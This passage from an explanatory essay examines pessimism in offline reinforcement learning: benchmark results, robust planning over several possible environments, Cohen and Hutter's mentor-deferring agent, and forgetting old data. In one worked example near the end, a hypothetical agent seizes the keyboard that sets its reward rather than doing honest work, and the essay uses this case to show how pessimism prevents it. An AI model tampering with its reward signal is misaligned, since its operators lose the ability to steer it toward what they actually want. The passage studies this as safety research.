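In the main experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, learners trained on a million recorded steps from 200 levels of each Procgen game and then played 100 new levels. The new levels had different layouts but the same rules, so they mostly tested the learners on new situations rather than on actions whose consequences had changed. The table gives average scores for six games after training on expert data.

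| Game | Imitation, training → new levels | CQL, training → new levels | IQL, training → new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.5 → 8.3 | 8.6 → 7.2 | 8.5 → 7.7 |
| Maze | 9.0 → 4.5 | 7.3 → 3.0 | 7.5 → 2.7 |
| Climber | 8.3 → 4.9 | 1.9 → 1.0 | 5.2 → 2.3 |
| Miner | 12.4 → 7.9 | 7.0 → 2.2 | 8.5 → 1.7 |
| BossFight | 7.2 → 5.9 | 8.6 → 8.1 | 8.5 → 7.6 |
| StarPilot | 20.9 → 17.7 | 26.4 → 22.4 | 24.1 → 22.9 |

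On new levels, imitation outscored all three cautious methods in 12 of the 16 games. When the researchers mixed in data from a weaker agent, which should have favored the cautious methods, imitation still outscored them in the same 12 games.

The scores on the training levels suggest that pessimism does not make learners fragile when conditions change. With expert data, imitation beat CQL in the same 14 games on both training and new levels. In Maze, imitation's score fell 4.5 points from training to new levels, and CQL's fell 4.3. Mediratta and colleagues found that with mixed data, the average gap between training and new levels was similar for all the methods. The cautious methods mainly had trouble learning from 200 levels at once, though they had done well on one level at a time.

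The kind of network can also matter more than pessimism. Mediratta and colleagues tested a second imitation method that used a transformer, the type of network behind language models. In Miner, it scored 11.1 on the training levels, close to plain imitation, but only 1.5 on new levels, where plain imitation scored 7.9. Both methods copied the expert, so pessimism about values can't explain the gap on new levels.

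The result also depends on which games are compared. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) tests a new method on CoinRun, Ninja, Jumper, Maze and CaveFlyer, chosen partly because offline methods had done poorly on them. All five are among the 12 games where imitation did best. A comparison limited to them would leave out BossFight and StarPilot, where pessimistic methods were clearly better.

The results were similar in WebShop, a simulated store with more than a million products, where a learner has to find and buy an item that matches a written instruction. Mediratta and colleagues used imitation, CQL and BCQ to train learners on human demonstrations for 398 instructions. Imitation had the highest average score on both old and new instructions. On the old instructions, BCQ bought exactly the right product slightly more often than imitation, apparently because it bought only when it was confident.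 That advantage disappeared on the new instructions, where imitation bought exactly the right product most often.

Training on a wider range of levels helped every method in Procgen. With the amount of data fixed at a million steps, raising the number of training levels from 200 toward 100,000 markedly improved scores on new levels. Ten times as much data from the same 200 levels barely helped. A lower confidence bound would rise with the extra trials but not with the extra levels.

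### The pattern of the penalties

Mediratta and colleagues compared whole algorithms, so they could not vary pessimism alone. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, came closer to isolating it. They simulated a two-jointed robot arm with its shoulder on the edge of a circle and had it reach for the center with its hand. The arm trained with its shoulder in four positions, a quarter-turn apart, and then had to work from any position on the edge. The right movement is always the same relative to the arm, so a learner that recognizes this can handle every position.

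The researchers gave a neural network values that were deliberately too low and varied how low they were. The underestimates followed the same pattern in all four training positions in one version, and a different pattern in each position in the other. The table gives the average score from new positions over 50 training runs, where 1 is the maximum.

| Largest underestimate | Same pattern in every position | Different patterns |
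|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Underestimating action values by ten times the maximum score did no harm as long as the pattern was consistent. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, the amount of pessimism doesn't matter if the best action's value stays far enough above the others. They also prove that, in some problems, mild pessimism with an inconsistent pattern does worse than extreme pessimism with a consistent one.

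Uneven data can easily produce an inconsistent pattern. Suppose the right movement has a mean of 0.80 and a wrong one 0.72, wherever the shoulder is. At the first position the right movement has 10,000 trials and the wrong one has 100. At the second position the numbers are reversed. With the penalties from the earlier two-action example, the bounds are:

- At the first position, 0.788 for the right movement and 0.598 for the wrong one.
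- At the second position, 0.678 for the right movement and 0.708 for the wrong one.

The system chooses the wrong movement at the second position only because people happened to try it more often there. Subtracting another 0.3 from all four bounds would make the system more pessimistic without changing either choice.

In a further experiment, the arm learned from data collected in one position. Ordinary IQL scored between 0.32 and 0.49 from new positions, depending on data quality. Adding rotated copies of the data raised this to between 0.61 and 0.94. The best method instead penalized the network for responding differently to an observation and its rotated copy, and scored between 0.85 and 0.98. Neither change was meant to make the learner less pessimistic.

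This is one simple task, and Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may only work when designers already know which differences don't matter. Designers would also be assuming that the consequences of actions stay the same. If someone tilted the table so that gravity pulled the arm to one side, a network trained to treat every position alike would repeat its mistake in every position.

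Other work also points to causes besides pessimism. Park and colleagues conclude in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) that offline learners often fall short because their policies generalize poorly to situations outside the data, and that data with wide coverage can help even if the behavior in it is far from ideal. In *Towards Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wang and colleagues propose methods for unseen environments and prove that these can find nearly optimal policies there. If their proofs carry over to harder problems, the weakness lies in methods built for a single environment, and designers could correct it without giving up caution.

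### When the same movement has a new effect

Pessimism over actions faces a harder test when the same actions have different consequences. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this case. A simulated robot has plenty of experience in one world and has to perform in another with the same goals, situations and available actions but different physics. In some tasks, friction or gravity is between a tenth and five times its original strength. In others, a joint bends less far, a leg is shorter, or the walls of a maze have moved.

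The robot also gets a little data from the new world. When it can practice in both worlds, it takes a million steps in the old one and 100,000 in the new one. When the new-world data are a fixed record, that record contains only 5,000 steps for most tasks. Lyu and colleagues score the results on a scale where a policy that acts at random gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

No method did best across all the kinds of change, and none achieved a meaningful score in the mazes. Training on data from the old and new worlds as if they were one world worked surprisingly well in many tasks. In the tests with a fixed record, methods that applied a conservative penalty could beat methods that imitated the record. They did so in two robot tasks with expert records from the old world, and in two others where the fixed record came from the new world.

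So pessimism can work better than copying after a change. One likely reason is that imitation repeats old behavior whether or not it still works, while a learner that estimates the value of each action can switch when new data favor a different one. But the pessimistic methods also had data from after the change, and the benchmark doesn't show how they would have done with only the old data. It is therefore better evidence of how quickly a learner adapts than of how well pessimism protects it before any new data arrive.

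Lyu and colleagues also compared scores in the old and new worlds on two tasks and found no consistent relationship. Some methods did well in the old world and poorly in the new one, while another did the reverse. An expert record from the old world didn't guarantee a better result either. Two tasks are not many, but the finding is a reason not to rely on a good record under old conditions to predict results under new ones.

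### A thousand decisions

None of these benchmarks counts the harm that pessimism prevents, so an invented example has to do. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, each with a choice between familiar and untried options. Untried options do harm 10% of the time and familiar ones 0.1% of the time. Without pessimism, the system chooses an untried option 200 times, and with pessimism only 20 times. The expected number of harms is

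$$\text{without: } 200u + 800f \qquad\qquad \text{with: } 20u + 980f$$

where $u$ is the harm rate of untried options and $f$ is that of familiar ones. Under the original conditions, pessimism reduces expected harms from about 21 to 3. The table shows what happens if conditions then change and familiar options become more dangerous, while untried ones stay as they were.

| Harm rate of familiar options | Expected harms without pessimism | Expected harms with pessimism | Difference |
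|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.8 | 3.0 | 17.8 fewer |
| 5% | 60 | 51 | 9 fewer |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | none |
| 15% | 140 | 149 | 9 more |

Pessimism replaces 180 untried choices with familiar ones, so it prevents 180(*u* − *f*) harms, where *u* and *f* are the harm rates of untried and familiar options. It breaks even when the two rates are equal and helps whenever *f* is lower, even after a serious deterioration. But at a familiar rate of 5%, the system causes 51 harms instead of the 3 its designers expected, and 49 of them come from familiar options. The system still looks good compared with a reckless one, so anyone relying on that comparison could easily miss how much worse things have become.

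A change may also make untried options more dangerous. If their harm rate rises to 20% while the rate for familiar options rises to 15%, pessimism again prevents nine harms. Only the difference between the rates affects how much pessimism helps, although both rates affect the total number of harms.

The break-even point also assumes that all harms are equally bad. If each harm from an untried option counts as ten ordinary harms, then at a familiar rate of 15% the total is 320 without pessimism and 167 with it. This is a good argument for pessimism wherever an untried action could be catastrophic, but the same reasoning is an argument against pessimism if the familiar action is the one that can cause an explosion.

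Designers usually have to decide whether to use pessimism before they know whether conditions have changed. In the earlier example of year-old data, the chance of a change was 31%. If a change would raise the familiar action's rate of harm from 0.1% to 15%, the average rate is about 4.7%, and pessimism reduces expected harms from about 58 to 48. Pessimism would do more harm than good on average only if the chance of such a change exceeded about two in three. With these numbers, it is usually still worth using, though most of the expected harm remains.

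### A cure for overestimation

Defenders of pessimism can reply that nobody promised it would pass tests under new conditions. Designers introduced it to stop offline learners from overestimating actions outside the data, and it does that. Ni and colleagues, who want offline learning to put more weight on adaptability, describe this technical concern as the main motive for conservative methods. They add that such methods also suit high-stakes settings, and they accept that moderate conservatism may still be necessary. If designers relax the pessimism, overestimation can return.

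The reply is right about the method. Pessimism isn't to blame for harms from familiar options, which it wasn't designed to prevent. The Procgen results don't show that it causes failures on new levels, and the experiments with reward models show large gains on the problem it was designed to solve. In the invented example, it still cuts the harms from untried options from 20 to 2 in every row of the table.

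But the reply doesn't justify using pessimism as a general safety measure, which also depends on familiar options being safe. A developer who says a system is safe because it sticks to well-tried actions is making a claim about the other 980 decisions, and correcting overestimates of untried actions provides no evidence for that claim. Ni and colleagues also cite recent evidence that planning many steps ahead can control overestimation, which weakens the case for pessimism as the default even for that purpose.

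The two claims also need very different amounts of fresh evidence. Suppose the untried options still do harm 10% of the time. An operator needs 29 harmless trials under current conditions to show with 95% confidence that familiar options do harm less often than that, and therefore that pessimism still helps. Showing that familiar options are still as safe as they used to be, with a 0.1% rate of harm, takes nearly 3,000.

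## Pessimism over environments, forgetting and adaptation

Showing that familiar options are still safe can take thousands of trials under current conditions, and a system often has to act before anyone has run them. Designers can instead make the system allow for change when it chooses, by planning for several possible environments, giving less weight to old results, or continuing to test its options. Each of these methods sacrifices some performance when conditions have stayed the same.

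### Planning for the worst of several worlds

*Pessimism over environments* means choosing the policy that does best in the worst of a set of possible worlds:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi, P)$$

Here $P$ gives the probabilities of what follows each action, $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under those probabilities, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of possibilities to plan for.

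Suppose a cook considers two worlds, one with clean air in the kitchen and one with gas. Striking a match immediately is worth 1 in clean air and −100 in gas. Opening the windows first is worth 0.9 in clean air and 0.8 in gas. A pessimistic cook compares the worst cases, −100 and 0.8, and opens the windows, even if a cold hides the smell of gas. Thousands of uneventful mornings don't change this choice as long as the cook still considers the world with gas.

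Researchers studied planning with uncertain probabilities as early as the 1970s, and it has been an active field since the mid-2000s. One motive is estimation error. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy can be very sensitive to the probabilities it assumes, which people often estimate badly. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, describes the remedy as a game. The planner picks a policy, and an adversary who has seen it picks the probabilities. If the adversary can choose separately for each situation and action, the planner can work backward from the last decision:

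$$V_n(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_p\big[r(s,a,s') + V_{n+1}(s')\big]$$

$V_n(s)$ is the best total reward the planner can guarantee from situation $s$ at decision $n$, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $s'$ is the next situation. The only difference from ordinary planning is the minimum. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found a way to calculate this minimum with practically no extra computation.

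The set determines what this protects against. Iyengar builds it from past data, including all probabilities reasonably consistent with the record, so it covers only sampling error. For a single decision, the worst mean consistent with the record is the lower confidence bound, so the robust planner assigns 0.788 to the familiar action and 0.728 to the unfamiliar one, as before. More data of the same kind shrink the set around the probabilities that held before conditions changed.

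If the machine that earns one unit per run has run 10,000 times without breaking, its record is consistent with a breaking chance of up to 0.03% per run, and the worst-case total is 97 out of 100. That worst case doesn't account for wear. The machine is now worn and breaks 1% of the time, so the real total is 50. To cover wear, a designer has to add it to the set of environments, say by allowing a breaking chance of up to 2%, which lowers the worst-case total to 34.

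Suppose the owner could instead rent a reliable machine and end up with 60 after paying the rent. If the old machine is worn, a planner with the narrow set keeps it and gets 50, while one with the wide set rents and gets 60. But renting gives up 40 if the old machine isn't worn. With these numbers, the wide set does better on average only if the chance of wear is above 80%.

### The same deduction for every action

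A designer who has no particular change in mind might allow for the possibility that every action has become worse by the same amount. In the two-action example, a possible loss of 0.2 lowers the bounds to 0.588 and 0.528. The system is more pessimistic about both actions but still chooses the familiar one.

A null action can change this. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0.6 but could also have lost 0.2. After the deduction, it scores 0.4 and comes last, so it wins only if the designer exempts it.

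| | Record only | All may have lost 0.2 | All but the null action | Only the familiar action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar action | 0.788 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| Unfamiliar action | 0.728 | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.728 |
| Null action | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| **Choice** | **Familiar** | **Familiar** | **Null** | **Unfamiliar** |

The record is the same in every column, so the designer's assumptions about change determine the choice. Exempting the null action is reasonable for a half-written report, which will be no worse tomorrow if left alone, but not for a car on a winding road. The last column requires the designer to know a specific fact, such as that the familiar action depends on a gas supply and the unfamiliar one doesn't.

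### Which changes can happen together

It also matters whether several things can go wrong at once. Iyengar's method relies on *rectangularity*, the assumption that the adversary's choice in one place does not limit its choices elsewhere. Researchers commonly assume some form of it, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, because it keeps the calculation manageable. But according to *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the resulting plans can be very conservative when the probabilities depend on a few shared causes. For example, a power cut disables the electric stove and a gas leak rules out the gas one. A planner who treats the two as unrelated has to prepare for both on the same evening.

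*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example of how much this can matter. On every other step, a planner chooses between two actions without knowing which leads to a good state, with a reward of 1, and which leads to a bad state, with no reward. Grand-Clément compares a policy that must choose the same way every time with one that can use what it has seen. The first can do no better than choose at random each time, while the second chooses at random once, sees which state it reaches, and then repeats the action or switches. The table gives the total rewards for a discount factor of 0.99 and adds the case where the adversary can choose separately for each action.

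| What the planner assumes | Best guaranteed total (maximum 49.7) |
|---|---|
| Either action may lead to the bad state, whatever the other does | 0 |
| Exactly one action is good, but it may be a different one each time | 24.9 |
| Exactly one action is good, and it is always the same one | 49.3 |

So a planner can be pessimistic about which world it is in and still do almost as well as possible, provided that the world stays the same long enough for it to learn. But planning with linked changes is computationally hard. Grand-Clément proves that for general sets, even finding the worst case of one given policy can be *NP-hard*, so no known method is fast on all such problems.

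### An agent that leaves new things to its mentor

The robust methods of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui assume that the probabilities are approximately known everywhere. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that learning them would mean observing every failure that the method is supposed to avoid. They designed an idealized agent without this requirement. At each step, it does the following:

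1. It assigns a weight to every *world-model* it can conceive of. A world-model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent updates the weights as evidence comes in, by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their combined weight exceeds a fixed number β.
3. It scores each policy by its expected reward in the worst of these models, and picks the policy with the highest score.
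4. It decides whether to follow that policy or let a human mentor choose the next action. To do this, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds its own worst-case score by a random margin, it defers to the mentor. It also defers if its own worst-case score is zero.

Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.70 to a world where the stove works normally, 0.27 to one where it burns a little weakly, and 0.03 to one where gas has leaked. Lighting the stove is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 in these worlds, and waiting for a repair is worth 0.5 in all of them. With β at 0.95, the agent considers only the first two worlds, whose weights sum to 0.97, and it lights the stove because the worst-case value of doing so is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for waiting. With β at 0.98, it must also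 consider the leak, so the worst-case value of lighting the stove falls to 0 and the agent waits.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however high β is. These results describe only the long run, and the paper gives no limit on how long it takes, because a single step into a trap can rule out any recovery.

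### The theorem about unprecedented events

The main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. With at least the following probability, the agent will never be the one to cause $E$ for the first time:

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

Here $w$ is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true world-model, and $c$ is a number that is usually smaller for more complicated events. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is or that it is bad. The proof relies on an imaginary twin of the true world:

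1. The twin behaves exactly like the true world until $E$ happens. From then on, it pays zero reward forever.
2. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, the two worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against one and in favor of the other. The twin's weight stays at $c$ times the true model's weight.
3. Bad luck can lower the true model's weight, but rarely by much. The chance that it ever falls to a $k$-th of its starting value is at most $1/k$.
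4. The models that the agent leaves out of its set have a combined weight below $1-\beta$. A twin with more weight than that must therefore be in the set.
5. While the twin is in the set, a policy whose next action causes $E$ has a worst-case score of zero. The agent chooses a policy with a higher score or, if there isn't one, defers to its mentor.

(Cohen and colleagues' later argument about imitated policies uses a similar device, an explanation that fits the whole past and departs from it at an unprecedented event.)

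This improves on counting trials, which requires someone to decide which past events were trials of the same action. Here, every sufficiently simple description of an event has its own twin. If an organization has run a database command only on test systems, "running this command" has happened but "running this command on a live system" has not. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would therefore leave the first live run to its mentor, even if nobody had mentioned the difference.

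The agent can also distrust a familiar action. Cohen and Hutter reject the simpler rule of copying what the mentor has done in the same situation, because an action that was safe for the mentor may no longer be safe if the environment has changed. Their agent's world-models can depend on the whole history, so some of them predict that lighting the stove will go wrong from a certain day on. Before day 10,000, the event "lighting the stove on or after day 10,000" has never happened, so a pessimistic enough agent would let the mentor do it first. The agent can't defer to the mentor on every date, though, because only a limited number of such models can have enough weight to stay in the set it considers.

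### What the guarantee costs

Suppose $c$ is one in a million, $w$ is 0.5, and the designers will accept a 1% chance of failure. Then

$$1-\beta = 0.01 \times 10^{-6} \times 0.5 = 5 \times 10^{-9}$$

The agent must plan for every world it can conceive of except those in the least likely 5 × 10⁻⁹ of its beliefs. The twin starts with a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the agent stops planning for it only if that weight falls a hundredfold. The chance of this is at most 1%.

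Cohen and Hutter are not very concerned about $w$, since the agent can become fairly sure of the true world by watching its mentor for a long time before acting. But watching doesn't increase $c$, because the true model and its twin gain weight together. If the agent's initial weights halve with every extra bit of a model's description, a common choice, one in a million leaves room for about 20 bits to describe the event, which is less than three typed characters. For an event that takes 100 characters to describe, $1-\beta$ would have to be around 10⁻²⁴³.

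An agent this pessimistic would also hesitate over harmless novelties, because they have twins too. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) says it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety. He adds that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah likens the whole approach to limiting an agent's impact, and doubts that one method can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

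Much less pessimism may be enough for some purposes. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to a world where its reward depends on which keys someone presses on a keyboard, and 0.1 to one where it depends on how satisfied its operators are. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 in the first world and 0.1 in the second, and honest work is worth 0.8 in both. An agent that averages over both worlds seizes the keyboard, since 0.91 beats 0.8. With β at 0.95, both worlds are in the set, so seizing the keyboard scores only 0.1 and the agent works honestly. This protects against a proxy that no longer tracks what people want, which a count of trials can't do. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as informal and say that reassuring arguments of this kind need more rigor.

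Even at its strongest, the theorem covers only the first time an event happens. Once the event has happened without disaster, the twin that predicted disaster loses all its weight, and the agent may then repeat the event any number of times. If the mentor has lit the stove thousands of times, the theorem offers no protection against lighting it again after an unnoticed leak. "Lighting the stove with gas in the kitchen" is a new event, but the theorem defines events by what the agent has observed and done. No twin can predict disaster for this morning in particular if nothing in the agent's observations distinguishes it from other mornings.

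The agent also leaves the first try to a mentor whose experience comes from the old conditions, and the theorem allows the mentor to cause $E$. If the agent waits for a human to strike the first match after a gas leak, it satisfies the guarantee even though the kitchen explodes. Delayed harm is also a problem. An action that will probably cause $E$ later counts as a separate event, but michaelcohen notes that this event may be more complicated than $E$, which could require a higher β.

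No computer could run the agent with a rich set of world-models. michaelcohen suggests approximating the worst case with a second system that searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but in which the agent's plan does badly. He warns that the safety results might not hold under such shortcuts. The proofs also assume that the true world is among the models the agent considers. This assumption is mild for an agent that considers every computable world, but strong for any agent people could build.

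### Letting old results expire

A more practical approach is to stop relying on old data. Researchers study this in *bandit problems*, where a system repeatedly chooses among a few actions and sees only the result of the one it picked. When the actions' values can change over time, the system can use a *sliding window*, which keeps only the most recent results.

Suppose the familiar action's success rate falls from 0.80 to 0.30, as in the earlier example, and the system switches when the familiar action's bound drops below the unfamiliar action's 0.728. The table shows what happens if the system keeps only the latest results for each action. A false switch happens by chance while conditions are unchanged.

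| Results kept | Familiar action's bound before the change | Trials before the switch | Chance of a false switch at a given moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.788 | about 1,390 | practically none |
| Last 10,000 | 0.788 | about 1,200 | practically none |
| Last 3,000 | 0.778 | about 300 | practically none |
| Last 1,000 | 0.761 | about 70 | about 0.4% |
| Last 300 | 0.729 | 2 | nearly half |

A system with a window of 1,000 trials adapts about 20 times faster than one that keeps everything. But its 0.4% chance of a false switch at any given moment makes at least one very likely over 100,000 trials. With a window of 300, the familiar action loses nearly all the advantage of its long record, and the system again chooses an action with a high average and few trials, which pessimism was supposed to prevent.

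*Discounting* does the same thing more smoothly. Each time a new result arrives, the system multiplies the weight of every old result by a number slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.999, the estimate is about as precise as an ordinary average of 2,000 trials, and the switch takes about 95 trials.

The best length for a window depends on how fast conditions can change. The limits for drifting data given earlier were √(ν/r) for statistical error and rΔ for drift, where $r$ is the number of recent samples. Their sum is smallest at

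$$r = \left(\frac{\sqrt{\nu}}{2\Delta}\right)^{2/3}$$

If ν is 1 and the world can shift by 0.00001 per trial, the best window is about 1,360 trials and the combined limit is about 0.04, however long the record is. If the world can shift ten times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 290 trials and the limit rises to about 0.09. The designer has to supply Δ, so the limit again depends on an assumption about how much conditions can change.

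*Change detection* keeps the long record until there is evidence that it no longer applies. For example, a system could check the familiar action after every 100 trials and discard the older data if 65 or fewer succeeded. If the true success rate stays at 0.80, this raises a false alarm only about once in 300,000 trials. If the rate falls to 0.30, the check usually raises the alarm within about 130 trials. If it falls to 0.70, the alarm takes around 600 trials on average, compared with the roughly 18,700 trials that the system with the full record took to act. The check has to compare new results with a fixed standard, because comparing each hundred trials with the previous hundred would miss a slow decline.

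Forgetting can also backfire in a pessimistic system. Suppose the window covers the last 1,000 decisions, whichever action they involved. After 1,000 choices of the familiar action, the unfamiliar one has no results left in the window, and its bound drops to 0, the lowest possible score. If the familiar action's success rate then falls to 0.30, its bound settles at about 0.26, which is still above 0, so the system never switches.

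One remedy is to keep trying the alternative occasionally. If the system picks it for 1% of its decisions and remembers the last 10,000, it always has about 100 fairly recent results for the alternative. If the alternative's success rate is 0.10 lower, these tries lose about 10 successes in every 10,000 decisions. With a record of that length, the system lost about 760 successes when the familiar action collapsed, so the occasional tries are worthwhile, provided that a failed try does no lasting harm.

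### Policies that keep learning

Ni and colleagues take this further. Offline reinforcement learning usually aims for a finished policy, which people then put to use as it is. Many systems now go on learning afterward, and Ni and colleagues argue that offline training should prepare such systems to learn. They want a policy to have:

- *Memory*, so that it can act differently in the same situation after different experiences.
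- *Exploration*, so that it still sometimes tries actions whose value is uncertain.
- *Self-correction*, so that new evidence can reverse an early mistake.

A system can do this without further training, as when a language model uses results from earlier in the same conversation. It can also plan ahead with a model of the world, or keep adjusting its parameters.

Critics object that conservatism closes off options. If offline training gives a useful action a probability of one in a million, later training will include hardly any examples of it succeeding. They cite recent evidence that further training of large models often just changes how frequently existing behaviors occur and doesn't reliably produce new ones. The more strictly a system has learned to avoid untried actions, the fewer alternatives it has when a familiar one fails.

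The method they favor is to keep several possible environments in mind and update their probabilities during use:

$$\Pr(M \mid D, h) \;\propto\; \Pr(M \mid D)\,\Pr(h \mid M, D)$$

$M$ is a possible environment, $D$ is the old record, and $h$ is what has happened since. Suppose the record is a year old, so there is a 31% chance that the familiar action's success rate has fallen from 0.80 to 0.30. One failure raises that chance to 61%, and a second in a row raises it to 85%. The pessimistic learner with a record of 10,000 trials needed about 1,390 more before it switched. The system in this example adjusts faster because its model already included the possible change and the success rate that would follow.

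Ni and colleagues' position paper doesn't test its proposal. They point out that few benchmarks measure whether a policy trained offline can improve once it is in use. They also say that guarantees for changed conditions remain an open question, and that exact calculation over many environments is usually infeasible. Designers often use ensembles instead, but these miss any error that all the models share.

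### When one error is final

The strongest case for conservatism is that some mistakes leave no chance to learn from them. Suppose a system will make 1,000 decisions. There is again a 31% chance that the familiar action's success rate has fallen from 80% to 30%, and an alternative reliably succeeds 70% of the time. An adaptive policy tries the familiar action 20 times and keeps it only if it succeeds at least 12 times. In the last column, the first failure ends the run if conditions have changed.

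| Policy | Expected successes if the system can recover | Expected successes if a failure after the change is final |
|---|---|---|
| Always the familiar action | 645 | 552 |
| Always the alternative | 700 | 700 |
| Try the familiar action, then decide | 765 | 551 |

Trying the familiar action first is clearly the best policy when the system can recover from failures. It is a mistake when the system can't recover, and the adaptive policy then does no better than one that never learns. A planner that prepares for the worse of the two cases chooses the alternative in both. This gives up 65 successes when the system can recover and gains about 150 when it can't.

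In this example, trying the familiar action is the dangerous experiment. Pessimism over actions would be the wrong kind of caution because it would lead an agent to choose that action based on its past record. The argument from irreversible harm supports pessimism about possible worlds, but only sometimes supports a preference for what people have done before.

Cohen and Hutter give a more general reason to be wary of exploration. They cite another of their papers, which shows that a guarantee of eventually becoming optimal in every environment is incompatible with safe behavior. An agent that must never miss a better option has to keep trying things, some of which may be traps.

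Ni and colleagues can reply that an adaptive policy need not be reckless. The kind of policy they favor tries an uncertain action only if the expected benefit of learning exceeds the expected loss, and they note that adaptive policies can also be risk-averse. In the last column, such a policy would calculate that the trial wasn't worthwhile and choose the alternative from the start. This reply is sound if the possible environments include the one in which a failure is final. If that environment is left out, an adaptive system will explore with confidence, and a robust planner will be just as unprepared.

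The two sides are therefore closer than they seem, and a system can combine their approaches by experimenting where it can undo mistakes and holding back where it can't. But it has to know whether a mistake can be undone, and this can depend on a detail. For example, a customer could have undone the PocketOS deletion on the hosting company's website but not through the programming interface.
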